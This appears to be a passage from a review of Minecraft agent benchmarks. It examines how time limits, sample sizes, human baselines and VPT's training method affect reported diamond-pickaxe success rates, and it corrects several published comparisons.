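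Optimus-1 also had a night vision effect, which brightens dark places. Baker and colleagues raised the brightness for VPT too, because players in online videos often do. A brighter cave makes lava and ore easier to spot, but this matters little to an agent whose tools return a list of blocks.

Agents could continue after a death in EviCraft's full game, as VPT could, but not in its separate stages or in the MineRL competitions. Results for the iron pickaxe give some idea of how much respawning helps. DeepSeek completed that stage in 15 of 30 attempts under G, and 9 of the 15 failures were deaths. In the full game, where it could respawn and had more time, it reached the iron pickaxe in 92% of runs.

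The difficulty setting determines how dangerous monsters are, and on "peaceful" there are almost none. Yi and colleagues used "easy", the next level up, and monsters still caused all nine of those deaths. A success rate measured on peaceful would leave out one of the main reasons agents fail.

Researchers also have to choose the worlds. The MineRL organisers picked one for each test episode and kept it secret so that entrants could not prepare for it. Li and colleagues used different worlds for at least 30 attempts at each task. Yi and colleagues reused ten saved worlds, which makes the comparison between G and L more precise but gives less evidence about other worlds. They also moved five of the starting points, for example from a treetop to the ground.

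An agent that starts with tools can skip most of the task. *Optimus-1* compares its agent with two earlier ones, DEPS and JARVIS-1, that had tools from the start. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports two diamond tests in MineDojo. In one, the agent went through the whole chain and obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts. In the other, it started on the 11th level with an iron pickaxe and succeeded as soon as diamond ore was in view and less than two units away, without having to mine the ore or craft anything from it.

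| Test | What the agent receives | How it crafts | Starting inventory | Death and other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL ObtainDiamond, 2019 | 64 × 64 picture, item counts | One command | Empty | Death ends the episode |
| VPT | 128 × 128 picture | Mouse and menus | Empty | Death costs the items carried |
| Auto MC-Reward, ore search | MineDojo observations | No crafting | Iron pickaxe | Starts underground, ends on reaching ore |
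| Optimus-1 | 640 × 360 picture | One command | Empty | More diamonds, night vision |
| EviCraft full game, G | Blocks seen or touched, pictures on request | One command | Empty | Death costs the items carried, easy difficulty |
| EviCraft full game, L | All blocks in nearby chunks, pictures on request | One command | Empty | Death costs the items carried, easy difficulty |
| EviCraft pickaxe stage | As in G or L | One command | Iron pickaxe, mining kit | Death ends the attempt, one fixed world |

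## Measuring success within a game-time budget

The time limit affects the task's difficulty as much as the interface does, but people often omit it when they quote results. VPT's 2.5% success rate is for ten-minute episodes, while Optimus-1's 15.71% is for 30-minute episodes. Most agents would make more pickaxes with more time, so both rates are hard to interpret without their time limits.

### Success as a function of time

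Let T be an amount of game time. The success rate by time T is the share of episodes in which the agent has obtained the item by then:

S(T) = (episodes with the item by time T) ÷ (all episodes)

Suppose an agent plays ten episodes of 60 minutes each and makes the pickaxe in three of them, after 14, 25 and 52 minutes. Its success rate is 0% within 10 minutes, 10% within 20 minutes, 20% within 30 minutes and 30% within 60 minutes. All four rates are correct, but a reader who sees only one cannot work out the others.

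S(T) can never fall as T grows, because an episode that has succeeded by minute 20 has also succeeded by minute 30.

For the other seven episodes, we know only that the agent would have needed more than 60 minutes. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving them out gives an average time of about 30 minutes, which is far too low, and counting each one as 60 minutes still gives an average that is too low. The median time is safer, but it is known only if at least half of the episodes succeed. OpenAI's contractors made the pickaxe in fewer than half of their 20-minute episodes, so their median is above 20 minutes, but we don't know by how much.

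*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent that trains inside a learned simulation of the game, and describes getting a diamond as a task of over 20,000 actions. Playing 20,000 actions takes nearly 17 minutes. The minimum is lower, because VPT sometimes collected diamonds within 12,000 actions.

Researchers can run long episodes and read off the success rate at every shorter limit only if the agent would play the same way under those limits. A person who knows that ten minutes remain may skip the food and shelter they would seek with an hour left. The reverse problem arises when a trained agent runs for longer than its training episodes. VPT trained on the task only in ten-minute episodes, so that training gave it no experience of minute 40.

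### The budgets in use

Researchers have used time limits from 10 to 60 minutes. The same Beijing group built two of the agents. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEPS, which uses a language model to plan, and *JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor later that year.

| Budget | Steps | Test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
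| 10 minutes | 12,000 | VPT after reinforcement learning | Diamond pickaxe |
| 10 minutes | 12,000 | DEPS | One diamond |
| 15 minutes | 18,000 | MineRL competitions | One diamond |
| 20 minutes | 24,000 | OpenAI's contractors | Diamond pickaxe |
| 30 minutes | 36,000 | Optimus-1 and its human volunteers | Seven diamond tasks, including the pickaxe |
| 30 minutes | 36,000 | JARVIS-1, benchmark of over 200 tasks | Seven diamond tasks, including the pickaxe |
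| 60 minutes | 72,000 | JARVIS-1, extended test | Diamond pickaxe |
| 60 minutes | 72,000 | EviCraft, full game | Milestones up to the End portal |

The JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 studies both set their time limits based on the average time human players need for each task. This average seems hard to determine for diamonds, because the volunteers in the Optimus-1 study failed most of the diamond tasks, and an average over only those who finished would leave out the slower majority.

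Another reason to keep episodes short is to reduce computation. Baker and colleagues trained VPT on more than a million ten-minute episodes, which took about six days on 80 GPUs and nearly 57,000 CPUs. With a 30-minute limit, the same number of episodes would have taken three times as many steps.

A longer limit also brings new dangers, because a 60-minute episode includes three nights. If the agent loses everything it carries when it dies, extra time gives it more chances to find diamonds but also more chances to lose its tools. JARVIS-1 faced neither problem because Wang and colleagues set the difficulty to "peaceful", kept the world in permanent daylight, and let the agent keep its items when it died. An extra half hour there has little downside for the agent except wear on its tools.

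Authors sometimes confuse time budgets when they compare results. Wang and colleagues report that DEPS obtained a diamond in 0.59% of ten-minute episodes. They also cite rates of about 0.1% in 15 minutes for earlier agents and 20% "within 20 minutes" for VPT. VPT's episodes actually lasted ten minutes, so its rate was more than 30 times that of DEPS in the same game time. However, DEPS's planner had no training on the diamond task, whereas VPT trained for days on the diamond pickaxe.

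### JARVIS-1 at 20 and at 60 minutes

In the 2023 JARVIS-1 study, Wang and colleagues plot the success rate for the diamond pickaxe against game time. Across more than 300 episodes, the agent's success rate was 6.22% within 20 minutes and 12.5% within 60 minutes.

One way to judge the second number is to ask what would happen if the agent's chance of success stayed the same in every 20-minute period. It fails in a given period with probability 1 − 0.0622 = 0.9378, so it fails in all three periods with probability 0.9378³, and its success rate at 60 minutes is

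1 − (1 − 0.0622)³ ≈ 17.5%

JARVIS-1 succeeded in 12.5% of episodes within 60 minutes, about five points below the rate a constant chance of success would produce. Out of 300 episodes, about 19 would succeed in the first 20 minutes, leaving 281. If the chance of success stayed constant, about 34 of those would succeed over the next 40 minutes, but the 12.5% rate implies only about 19.

This is surprising because the first 20 minutes should be the least productive. The agent spends part of that time getting wood, stone and iron, while in later periods it can spend all its time looking for diamonds. If the shortfall is real, either the agent must have done worse as the episode went on or the episodes must have differed from one another.

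To illustrate the second explanation, suppose the agent has a 38% chance of success per 20 minutes in about one episode in six, and no chance in the others, perhaps because it is stuck in a hole or started too far from what it needs. The promising episodes tend to succeed early, so hopeless ones make up a growing share of those still running. This assumption fits both of JARVIS-1's numbers, and it predicts a very different result for a longer test.

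| | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for JARVIS-1 | 6.2% | 12.5% | Not reported |
| Same chance in every period | 6.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% |
| Only one episode in six can succeed | 6.2% | 12.5% | 15.5% |

But the shortfall may not exist. An appendix to the same study lists the same 6.22% success rate for the diamond pickaxe, from 692 episodes with a limit of 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. The agent also started with an iron axe, which speeds up chopping wood. If 6.22% is the rate at 30 minutes, a constant chance of success would give 1 − 0.9378², or about 12.1%, at 60 minutes, close to the reported 12.5%. The study does not explain why the two limits differ, so the data fit both an agent whose chance of success falls after 20 minutes and one whose chance stays constant.

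A cumulative success rate rises even if the agent never learns anything. Wang and colleagues are therefore mistaken to write that the growing success rates for the intermediate items show that the agent is "constantly improving its skills". If the agent were improving, episodes that had not yet succeeded would have a higher chance of success per minute late in the episode than early on. JARVIS-1's figures for the pickaxe suggest that this chance is constant at best.

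The comparison with VPT also has a problem with time limits. Wang and colleagues give VPT's success rate as 2.5% within 20 minutes and 3% within 60. Baker and colleagues had reported the same 2.5% for ten minutes, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether they measured it again. JARVIS-1 still does better, since its 20-minute rate of 6.22% is about twice VPT's 60-minute rate, and VPT's 20-minute rate can hardly be higher than that. But the headline claim that JARVIS-1 is up to five times as reliable comes from dividing its result after an hour by VPT's result after 20 minutes or less. When both have an hour, the ratio is about four.

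VPT gained very little from the extra time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to tools wearing out. When its pickaxe broke, VPT mined with unsuitable tools or crafted things it did not need, while JARVIS-1 made a new plan and a new pickaxe. VPT's training on ten-minute episodes would also explain it, because an agent that rarely has to replace an iron pickaxe in training has little reason to learn how.

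### How much of a result is luck

If an agent's true success rate is p and researchers run N episodes, the measured rate typically differs from p by about

√(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

For 7 successes in 1,000 episodes, a rate of 0.7%, the standard error is 0.26 percentage points. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 1.4%. This is higher than the range of 0.2% to 1.2% given by two standard errors on either side, because with so few successes the possible error is larger upwards than downwards. The true rate could plausibly be twice the measured rate, or less than half of it.

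The precision of a measured success rate depends mostly on the number of successes. When successes are rare, the standard error is roughly the rate divided by the square root of that number. With seven successes, the standard error is almost 40% of the rate, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 successes.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ForgER++, 1 diamond in 1,000 episodes | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
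| 7 successes in 1,000 episodes | 0.7% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| JARVIS-1, about 43 pickaxes in 692 episodes | 6.2% | 4.5% to 8.3% |
| Optimus-1, 11 pickaxes in 70 episodes | 15.7% | 8.1% to 26.4% |

An agent that never succeeds in testing may still have a true success rate above zero. As a rule of thumb, if an agent fails in all N test episodes, its true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ N. The agents of the MineRL teams that found no diamond in 100 test episodes could therefore have a true success rate as high as 3%, though their low scores make this unlikely.

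The JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 papers both specify at least 30 episodes per task. This is enough for easy items, but an agent that makes the diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes has a 47% chance of not making one in 30 attempts. The lowest nonzero success rate that 30 episodes can produce is 3.3%. Wang and colleagues state that they ran every task 30 times, but their 0.59% for DEPS must come from a larger test. The smallest test that gives 0.59% is one diamond in 169 episodes. If that was the test, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

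Comparing two agents takes more episodes than measuring one. Suppose one agent makes the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes and another in 5%. If each plays 100 episodes, the weaker agent will match or beat the stronger one 23% of the time. Each agent has to play about 900 episodes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 150 hours of game time per agent with a ten-minute limit and 900 hours with a 60-minute limit.

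The published figures are too noisy to support fine distinctions. Optimus-1 made a diamond pickaxe in 15.71% of 70 episodes but obtained a single diamond in only 9.09% of 64 episodes, although the single diamond should be easier. A diamond axe takes the same materials as the pickaxe, yet Optimus-1 made one in only 4% of 75 episodes. JARVIS-1 did better on the axe (9.86%) than on the pickaxe (6.22%). The simplest explanation is that chance accounts for much of these gaps. The pickaxe result is also the second highest of Optimus-1's seven diamond results, so quoting it alone gives a favorable picture of the agent.

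The intervals above also assume that the episodes are independent. EviCraft's runs were not, because each model played every world five times. If one world has diamonds near the starting point, all five runs there are more likely to succeed.

Chance also affects training, so two networks trained in the same way on the same data can differ in ability. Running more test episodes cannot remove this variation. Baker and colleagues trained each of their models once because of the cost, and argue that results usually vary little between training runs. The 2.5% therefore comes from one trained network, and how much a second would differ is unknown.

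### Other numbers that look like success rates

Some studies of agents that learn by trial and error report the share of training runs in which the agent ever found a diamond. A training run consists of many episodes, so this share can be very high even for an agent that almost always fails. If the agent succeeds in one episode in 1,000, a run of 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a run of 5,000 has a 99% chance. VPT's reinforcement learning lasted about 1.3 million episodes, so an agent with a success rate of one in a million would make at least one pickaxe in nearly three out of four runs of that length. Finding a diamond in every run is good evidence that the training method reliably discovers how to get one, but not that the trained agent can reliably do it again.

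Researchers may also test an agent at many points during training and report the best result, which favours lucky tests. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 2.5% throughout, and researchers test 20 saved versions for 100 episodes each. More than half the time, the best version will score 6% or more, although it is no better than the others. Researchers can avoid this by retesting the best version in new episodes and reporting the new result.

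Some studies also report an average over a group of tasks, which is a different measure. The JARVIS-1 study reports 8.99% for its diamond group, and the Optimus-1 study reports 11.61% for its own. Each figure averages the success rates for seven items (a single diamond, four tools, a sword and a jukebox), which need between one and three diamonds each. Every item has the same weight in the average, although JARVIS-1 played 692 episodes for the pickaxe and only 68 for the hoe.

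Group averages can hide large differences on a single task such as the diamond pickaxe. Li and colleagues report that Optimus-1 improves on JARVIS-1 by 29.28% in the diamond group, but this is a relative gain, from 8.98% to 11.61%, or less than three percentage points. On the pickaxe alone, Optimus-1's success rate is two and a half times JARVIS-1's, but Optimus-1 played in a world with extra diamonds.

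Average counts per episode are also easy to misread as success rates. Baker and colleagues tested the version of VPT that had learned only from video in 2,500 hour-long episodes, and it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per episode. That average could have come from 19% of the episodes having one table each, or from 2% having nine or ten. It shows only that at most 19% of the episodes had a table. The same problem would arise for diamonds, because VPT's reinforcement learning kept rewarding diamonds and pickaxes after the first.

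Finally, some studies report how long the agent took when it succeeded. Optimus-1 averaged about 32,000 steps for the diamond pickaxe, or nearly 27 of the 30 minutes allowed. This average is a poor measure of how good an agent is because it leaves out all the failures. In the diamond group, Li and colleagues report a shorter average time for DEPS (about 23,900 steps) than for JARVIS-1 (about 25,100), but DEPS succeeded in only 0.60% of attempts and JARVIS-1 succeeded 15 times as often.

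The average time to success also depends on the time limit. If success is rare and equally likely in every minute, successes are spread evenly over the episode, and their average time is about half the limit. The same agent would then average about 15 minutes in a 30-minute test and 30 minutes in a 60-minute test.

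## Human players as the comparison

VPT made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5% of its episodes, but people often fail at the task too. The best-known evidence comes from contractors whom OpenAI paid to play Minecraft while it was developing VPT. Interpreting an agent's score against theirs requires knowing who they were, what instructions they had and how long they played.

### OpenAI's contractors

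Baker and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a freelancing website, for people to play Minecraft in survival mode at $20 an hour, before fees and taxes. Applicants needed no experience with the game. The researchers took applications for one day and picked ten applicants at random. They later added more from the same pool and people the contractors recommended.

At first the contractors played as they normally would, because the researchers needed video paired with a record of key presses and mouse movements. Later they did set tasks, such as building a house in ten minutes. Baker and colleagues set the diamond pickaxe task for a different reason, to find out how long people take to make the pickaxe, and each item on the way to it, when the pickaxe is their goal.

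OpenAI published the players' instructions along with the recordings. Baker and colleagues gave the players 20 minutes and asked them not to look for villages. Players who started within sight of a village could use it, and those who fell into a cave could search it for diamonds. The researchers told them that running out of time was fine, since some worlds are unlucky.

The timer stopped whenever a human player had a menu open. Players craft and smelt in menus, so an attempt could last longer than 20 minutes of game time. VPT's 12,000 steps, however, included every step it spent crafting in menus.

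Baker and colleagues call the contractors proficient. The hiring process did not test for proficiency, but the contractors' speed in the early stages supports the claim.

| Goal | Median time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | 970 |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | 1,390 |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | 2,790 |
| Diamond pickaxe | Over 20 minutes | Over 24,000 |

A typical player had stone tools with almost 90% of the time left but ran out of time before making the pickaxe, so the last row has only a lower limit.

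### Ten minutes or twenty

Baker and colleagues set the contractors' success rates beside those of their best agent.

| Item | Contractors | VPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 57% | Over 80% |
| Diamond | 15% | Almost 20% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 12% | 2.5% |

The contractors' 12% success rate is almost certainly their rate after ten minutes, the length of the agent's episodes, although they had 20 minutes. The sentence with the human figures gives no time limit, but in the caption to a diagram of the item chain, Baker and colleagues explain that the diagram's percentages are the share of contractors who got each item within ten minutes.

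The medians support this reading. The diagram gives a median time for each item, but the caption lists the diamond pickaxe's median, and only that one, as unknown. Since the median for a diamond is known, at least half of the contractors' 20-minute attempts must have produced one, so the 15% for diamonds cannot be a 20-minute rate.

| Item | Contractors within 10 minutes | Contractors within 20 minutes |
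|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 57% | At least 57% |
| Diamond | 15% | At least 50% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 12% | Between 12% and 50% |

The contractors and the agent each had 10 minutes, not counting any menu time that the contractors' clock left out. But the contractors were planning for 20 minutes, so they had less reason to hurry than an agent trained on 10-minute episodes.

The contractors' diamond rate more than tripled in the second ten minutes. Baker and colleagues did not publish a 20-minute test of VPT, but Wang and colleagues reported in the JARVIS-1 study that its pickaxe rate was 3% after an hour. If VPT's diamond rate grew as slowly, the contractors would have overtaken it well before the 20-minute mark.

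### The last step

Dividing each success rate by the one before it gives the chance that a player who has one item goes on to get the next. The contractors got an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts and a diamond in 15%, so they got a diamond in about 26% (15 ÷ 57) of the attempts in which they got an iron pickaxe. This assumes that nobody gets a diamond without an iron pickaxe, which is nearly always true, though players can find diamonds in chests.

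| Step | Contractors | VPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Empty inventory to iron pickaxe | 57% | Over 80% |
| Iron pickaxe to diamond | 26% | About 25% |
| Diamond to diamond pickaxe | 80% | About 13% |
| All three steps | 12% | 2.5% |

Once they had an iron pickaxe, the agent and the contractors were about equally likely to find a diamond within the ten minutes. The agent collected diamonds more often only because it made the iron pickaxe more often. It fell behind only at the last step, getting from diamonds to a diamond pickaxe. If it had done this as reliably as the contractors, it would have made the diamond pickaxe in about 16% of episodes, more often than they did.

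An agent that found a diamond but never made the pickaxe may have run out of time before finding two more, or it may have had all three but no sticks or crafting table. The first is a weakness in mining and the second in planning, and the published rates do not show which was more common. The reward was not the problem, since crafting the pickaxe earned 8, as much as the three diamonds together at 8/3 each.

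Baker and colleagues do not report how many attempts the contractors made. If there were 100, then 15 reached a diamond and 12 of those ended with a pickaxe, which would give a 95% interval of 52% to 96% for the last step, from diamond to pickaxe. The low end is four times the agent's rate. The contractors' 15% diamond rate would have an interval of 9% to 24%, which includes the agent's 20%. With 100 attempts, then, chance could explain the agent's higher diamond rate but not its lower success rate at the last step.

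### What "human-level" covers

Baker and colleagues call their agent human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. OpenAI's announcement extended the claim to every item leading up to the diamond pickaxe, but not to the pickaxe itself. "Human-level" here means that the agent was at least as likely as these contractors to get each of those earlier items within ten minutes.

The two sides also played under different conditions, although on the same game engine.

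| Condition | Contractors | VPT agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1280 × 760 window | 128 × 128 pixels | Contractors |
| Brightness | "Gloomy", the default, with no way to change it | Raised above the default | Agent |
| Mouse | Moves freely | 11 possible movements per axis | Contractors |
| Recipe book | Can type a search | Has to browse with the mouse | Contractors |
| Time in menus | Timer stops | Timer runs | Contractors |
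| Villages | Not to go looking for them | No restriction | Agent |
| Length of attempt | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | Agent, at the ten-minute mark |

The contractors' window had about 60 times as many pixels as the agent's picture, so they could recognise ore from much further away. But the tunnels looked darker to them, because Baker and colleagues locked the contractors' brightness setting. Some contractors may also have opened the game's debug display, which shows the player's exact position, including depth. The researchers asked them not to, but the researchers' software did not prevent it.

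It is unclear whether the test conditions favored the human players or the agent. People would probably find more diamonds with a brighter screen, and the agent might too with a sharper picture, but Baker and colleagues tested neither change.

The contractors also had little reason to push themselves, since they earned $20 an hour whether or not they made the pickaxe. They were trying to do the job, but people racing for a prize would probably beat their 12% success rate.

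The agent had far more practice at the task than the contractors. Baker and colleagues report 16.8 billion frames of reinforcement learning in their appendix and a rounded 14 billion in their main text. At 20 frames a second, 16.8 billion frames is almost 27 years of non-stop play, in addition to what the agent had learned from videos. All the contractor play behind the paper's results came to about 4,500 hours, or half a year. Comparing the success rates of VPT and the contractors doesn't account for this difference in practice.

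### Twenty minutes and 24,000 actions

Baker and colleagues state several times that the diamond pickaxe takes proficient players more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The 24,000 figure is the 20-minute limit multiplied by 20 steps a second, not a count of players' actions. The contractors' true median time could be 21 minutes or 40.

Counting every step as an action overstates how much a human player does. Baker and colleagues found that players pressed no key and did not move the mouse in 35% of the steps in their recordings of human play. If the pickaxe attempts were similar, a player would do something in about 15,600 of the 24,000 steps. An agent still has to choose at every step, even if it chooses to do nothing, so 24,000 is a fair measure of its task.

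Later writers changed the meaning of the figure.

| Source | What takes 20 minutes or 24,000 actions | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Diamond pickaxe | Lower limit on the median |
| OpenAI, announcement | Diamond pickaxe | Lower limit on the "usual" time, and later on the average |
| InfoQ | Diamond pickaxe | Number of actions it can exceed |
| Hafner and colleagues | One diamond | Average |

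OpenAI's announcement, published alongside the paper, already called the median an average. The two can differ widely, because if just over half of the players took 21 minutes and the rest took 8, the median would be 21 minutes but the average only about 15. The average time for the pickaxe is probably above 20 minutes, since unlucky players can search for a very long time. But nobody can calculate it from attempts that stopped at 20 minutes, most of them without success.

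A news report by InfoQ (2022) did not mention the human players and stated that making the pickaxe can require over 24,000 actions. That is true, but VPT sometimes made one in under 12,000.

Hafner and colleagues, who built Dreamer 4, wrote in 2025 that experienced players take 20 minutes on average to collect one diamond, which they convert to 24,000 actions. They do not name a source for the figure, which had earlier been given as a lower limit for collecting three diamonds and making the pickaxe. It may still be roughly right for one diamond, because the contractors' median time was at most 20 minutes.

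Confusing collecting a diamond with crafting a diamond pickaxe makes little difference to the human results, since most contractors who found a diamond also made the pickaxe. It makes a large difference for an agent like VPT, which collected diamonds eight times as often as it made the pickaxe. Comparing an agent's diamond rate with a human time for the pickaxe therefore gives the agent an easier task than the person.

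Hafner and colleagues also have no human results from their own test, in which Dreamer 4 played for 60 minutes. Contractors with an hour would probably have found a diamond in most attempts, since they found one within 20 minutes in at least half of their attempts.

### The players on the MineRL server

Scheller and colleagues write that ObtainDiamond is rather easy for people and that experienced players find a diamond in less than 15 minutes, citing the paper that introduced the MineRL recordings. They give no success rate, so the claim could mean that experienced players nearly always find a diamond that quickly or only that they can.

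Scheller and colleagues do report an average score. The human recordings averaged 1,004 points, while their agents averaged about 40. The scoring rules make it possible to estimate how many of those players found a diamond. A recording with every item is worth 1,571 points, and one with everything except the diamond is worth 547. Let d be the share of recordings that include a diamond. If all the others got as far as an iron pickaxe, then

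547 + 1,024d = 1,004

and d is about 45%. If all the others scored nothing, then 1,571d = 1,004 and d is about 64%. The true share must lie between these values. Patil and colleagues' set of 117 recordings fits this range, since 67 of them, or 57%, ended with a diamond.

These players did better than OpenAI's contractors did in ten minutes, but they may have had much more time. Scheller and colleagues report training on recordings of up to 60,000 frames, or 50 minutes, while agents in the competition had to stop after 15 minutes. The players had also chosen the task themselves from a list. Their score of 1,004 points shows that people can do the task and that the agents of 2019 were far behind, but it does not give a typical player's success rate within 15 minutes.

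### Optimus-1's volunteers

Li and colleagues collected their own human baseline for Optimus-1. They recruited ten volunteers, each with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, paid them $25 each and asked them to attempt every task in the benchmark ten times. This solves some problems with OpenAI's baseline, because the players had a known minimum of experience and the same time limits as the agent.

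The volunteers succeeded in 16.98% of attempts in the diamond group, compared with 11.61% for Optimus-1. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent is close to human players. They report human results only as averages over each task group, so the agent's 15.71% on the diamond pickaxe cannot be compared with a human success rate for that task.

The baseline also looks too low. The diamond group has seven tasks, so each volunteer should have made 70 attempts and failed about 58 of them. If each failure had lasted the full 30 minutes, each volunteer would have spent about 29 hours failing at diamond tasks, for $25. The benchmark also has 60 other tasks. Volunteers more likely gave up early or skipped some attempts.

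The 16.98% success rate suggests that the players did not all complete the plan. Ten people making ten attempts at each of seven tasks would produce 700 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 700 gives 16.98%, since 118 is 16.86% and 119 is 17%. The average times are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues give 745 seconds for a successful diamond attempt, which is about 14,900 steps, but list 16,238 steps.

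The volunteers completed 86% of iron tasks within ten minutes, while OpenAI's contractors had a 57% success rate for the iron pickaxe in the same time. Part of that gap is expected because the volunteers were aiming for the iron item itself and may have had the agent's one-command crafting. But the volunteers completed only 17% of diamond tasks in 30 minutes, even with extra diamonds, while at least half of the contractors' attempts produced a diamond within 20 minutes in ordinary worlds. Players who reach iron so quickly should not do so much worse at diamonds, which is another reason to suspect that the volunteers stopped early. If they did, the gap between Optimus-1 and human performance is larger than the difference between the two averages.

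| Human baseline | Players | Task | Time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contractors | Ten at first, later more; total for this task unknown | Diamond pickaxe | 10 of 20 minutes | 12% |
| OpenAI's contractors | As above | One diamond | 10 of 20 minutes | 15% |
| MineRL recordings | Volunteers on a public server | One diamond | Some recordings up to 50 minutes | 45% to 64%, estimated from scores |
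| Optimus-1's volunteers | Ten, with 20 hours' experience or more | Average of seven diamond tasks | 30 minutes | 16.98% |

### What a better baseline would record

The most useful addition would be the full time curve for each item, which would let researchers compare an agent with people at 10, 20 or 60 minutes without guessing. This would require attempts of at least 60 minutes, since the contractors' recordings don't cover what happens after the timer runs out. Giving some players a ten-minute limit would also help show how much the deadline changes their results.

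A human comparison also needs a measure of players' skill. Hours of past play are easy to collect but crude, since someone can spend 20 hours building houses and never look for a diamond. The time a player takes to make stone tools would be a useful supplement, because it is quick to measure and depends little on luck. Researchers could then compare a new group's median with the contractors' median of 2.3 minutes.

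A baseline should also report how many people played and how many attempts each one made. If two players make 100 attempts between them, the result mostly reflects their skill. Spreading those attempts across five players is better, and across 20 is better still, because the result then depends less on any one person.

Human players should have the same screen, brightness and crafting method as the agent, as far as possible. Yi and colleagues came close to this with EviCraft's volunteers, who used the agent's own commands. But people who have never used such commands are beginners at the interface, even if they know the game well. A study could report results for two groups, one using the agent's interface and one playing normally.

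Measuring human performance on this task is inexpensive. A researcher needs roughly 264 attempts to measure a success rate of about 12% with a standard error of two percentage points. At 20 minutes each, that is 88 hours of play, or $1,760 at the $20 an hour OpenAI paid. One-hour attempts would cost about $5,300. By comparison, Baker and colleagues spent around $160,000 on contractors over the whole project.

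OpenAI's existing recordings could fill some of the gaps. For each segment of play, Baker and colleagues released a file that lists the player's inventory at every step and whether a menu was open. Each file name includes a pseudonym for the player. Anyone can use these files to work out when each contractor got each item, count the players and attempts, and calculate the success rates with and without the time spent in menus. Some segments are missing because of network errors, so a few attempts would be incomplete.

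## Agents trained on human play and by trial and error

Baker and colleagues used 1,962 hours of their contractors' play to train a model that works out which keys a player pressed in a video, which let them train VPT on web videos. Google DeepMind later used the contractors' published recordings to train Dreamer 4, an agent that never practised in the game. An earlier DeepMind agent, DreamerV3, learned to collect diamonds without any human recordings. Of the three agents, only VPT attempted to make a diamond pickaxe.

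### How VPT learned from web videos

Behavioural cloning requires a record of the player's actions, but a web video shows only the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore used an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers the player's action at each frame of a clip. It receives 128 frames (6.4 seconds) and can use those after an action as well as those before it. If a tree gets closer from one frame to the next, the player was probably walking forward. Cloning is harder because the policy has only the past frames and must predict what the player wants to do next.

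On recordings held back from training, the model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Near the ends of a clip, it has few or no frames on one side to work from, so the researchers ran it on overlapping clips from each video and kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames of each clip.

To test how much labelled play this takes, they trained inverse models on different amounts of it, used each model to label the same videos, and cloned a policy from each set of labels. With less than 10 hours of labelled play, the cloned policy crafted nothing. Beyond 100 hours, which would cost about $2,000, they saw little gain.

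Baker and colleagues used their best inverse model to label the 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the labelled video by behavioural cloning. Training took nine days on 720 GPUs. Early versions stood still in more than 95% of steps, far more often than people do, so the researchers removed idle frames from the training data.

The cloned model chopped trees, made planks and occasionally made a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under its feet. It never made a wooden pickaxe. Smaller versions of the model made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video.

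Baker and colleagues then tried further cloning on two narrower sets of recordings. Training on about 3,000 hours of web video from the first five minutes in a new world made the model craft 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before, but added no new skills. Training instead on about 420 hours of contractors building a house from scratch produced a model that made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original model, along with wooden and stone tools.

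Baker and colleagues chose the early-game model as the starting point for reinforcement learning in the main experiment, based on a preliminary test. The house-building model was ahead at first, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game model overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron.

### Rewards for items and a penalty for forgetting

Baker and colleagues trained the cloned model to pursue a diamond pickaxe by rewarding it for each item a person might gather on the way. They listed these items by working backwards from the pickaxe. They used a model with 248 million parameters for this stage to save computing power.

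| Tier | Items and the number that earn a reward | Reward per kind of item | Total for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 11 cobblestones, 1 each of crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe and furnace | 1 | 8 |
| Coal | 5 pieces of coal, 16 torches | 2 | 4 |
| Iron | 3 ores, 3 ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 | 12 |
| Diamond | 3 diamonds, 1 diamond pickaxe | 8 | 16 |

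The reward for each kind of item is divided among the units, so a log earns 1/8 and an iron ingot 4/3. Otherwise the agent might keep making planks instead of the one crafting table it needs. An agent that collects everything in the table earns 40 points, and further diamonds and diamond pickaxes earn more.

Trial and error can wipe out a skill before the skill has earned anything. The cloned model had learned from videos of people using furnaces, so it may have had some tendency to put ore into one. That tendency is worth nothing until the agent has ore, fuel and a furnace. In the meantime, rewards for chopping trees keep changing the same network and can erase it. Baker and colleagues therefore penalised the agent for drifting away from the cloned model:

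penalty = ρ × Σ p(a) ln(p(a) ÷ q(a))

The sum runs over all possible actions *a*. The cloned model gives each action the probability p(a), and the agent gives it q(a). The penalty is zero when the two agree, and it grows quickly when the agent gives a very low probability to an action the cloned model would often take. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each round of training. After about 4,000 rounds it was below 0.03, so the agent could depart further from human habits late in training than at the start.

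The penalty replaced the bonus for acting unpredictably that reinforcement learning often includes. The bonus is meant to help an agent explore, but random key presses achieve very little in Minecraft. With the penalty, an agent that has not yet learned what to do falls back on what people usually do.

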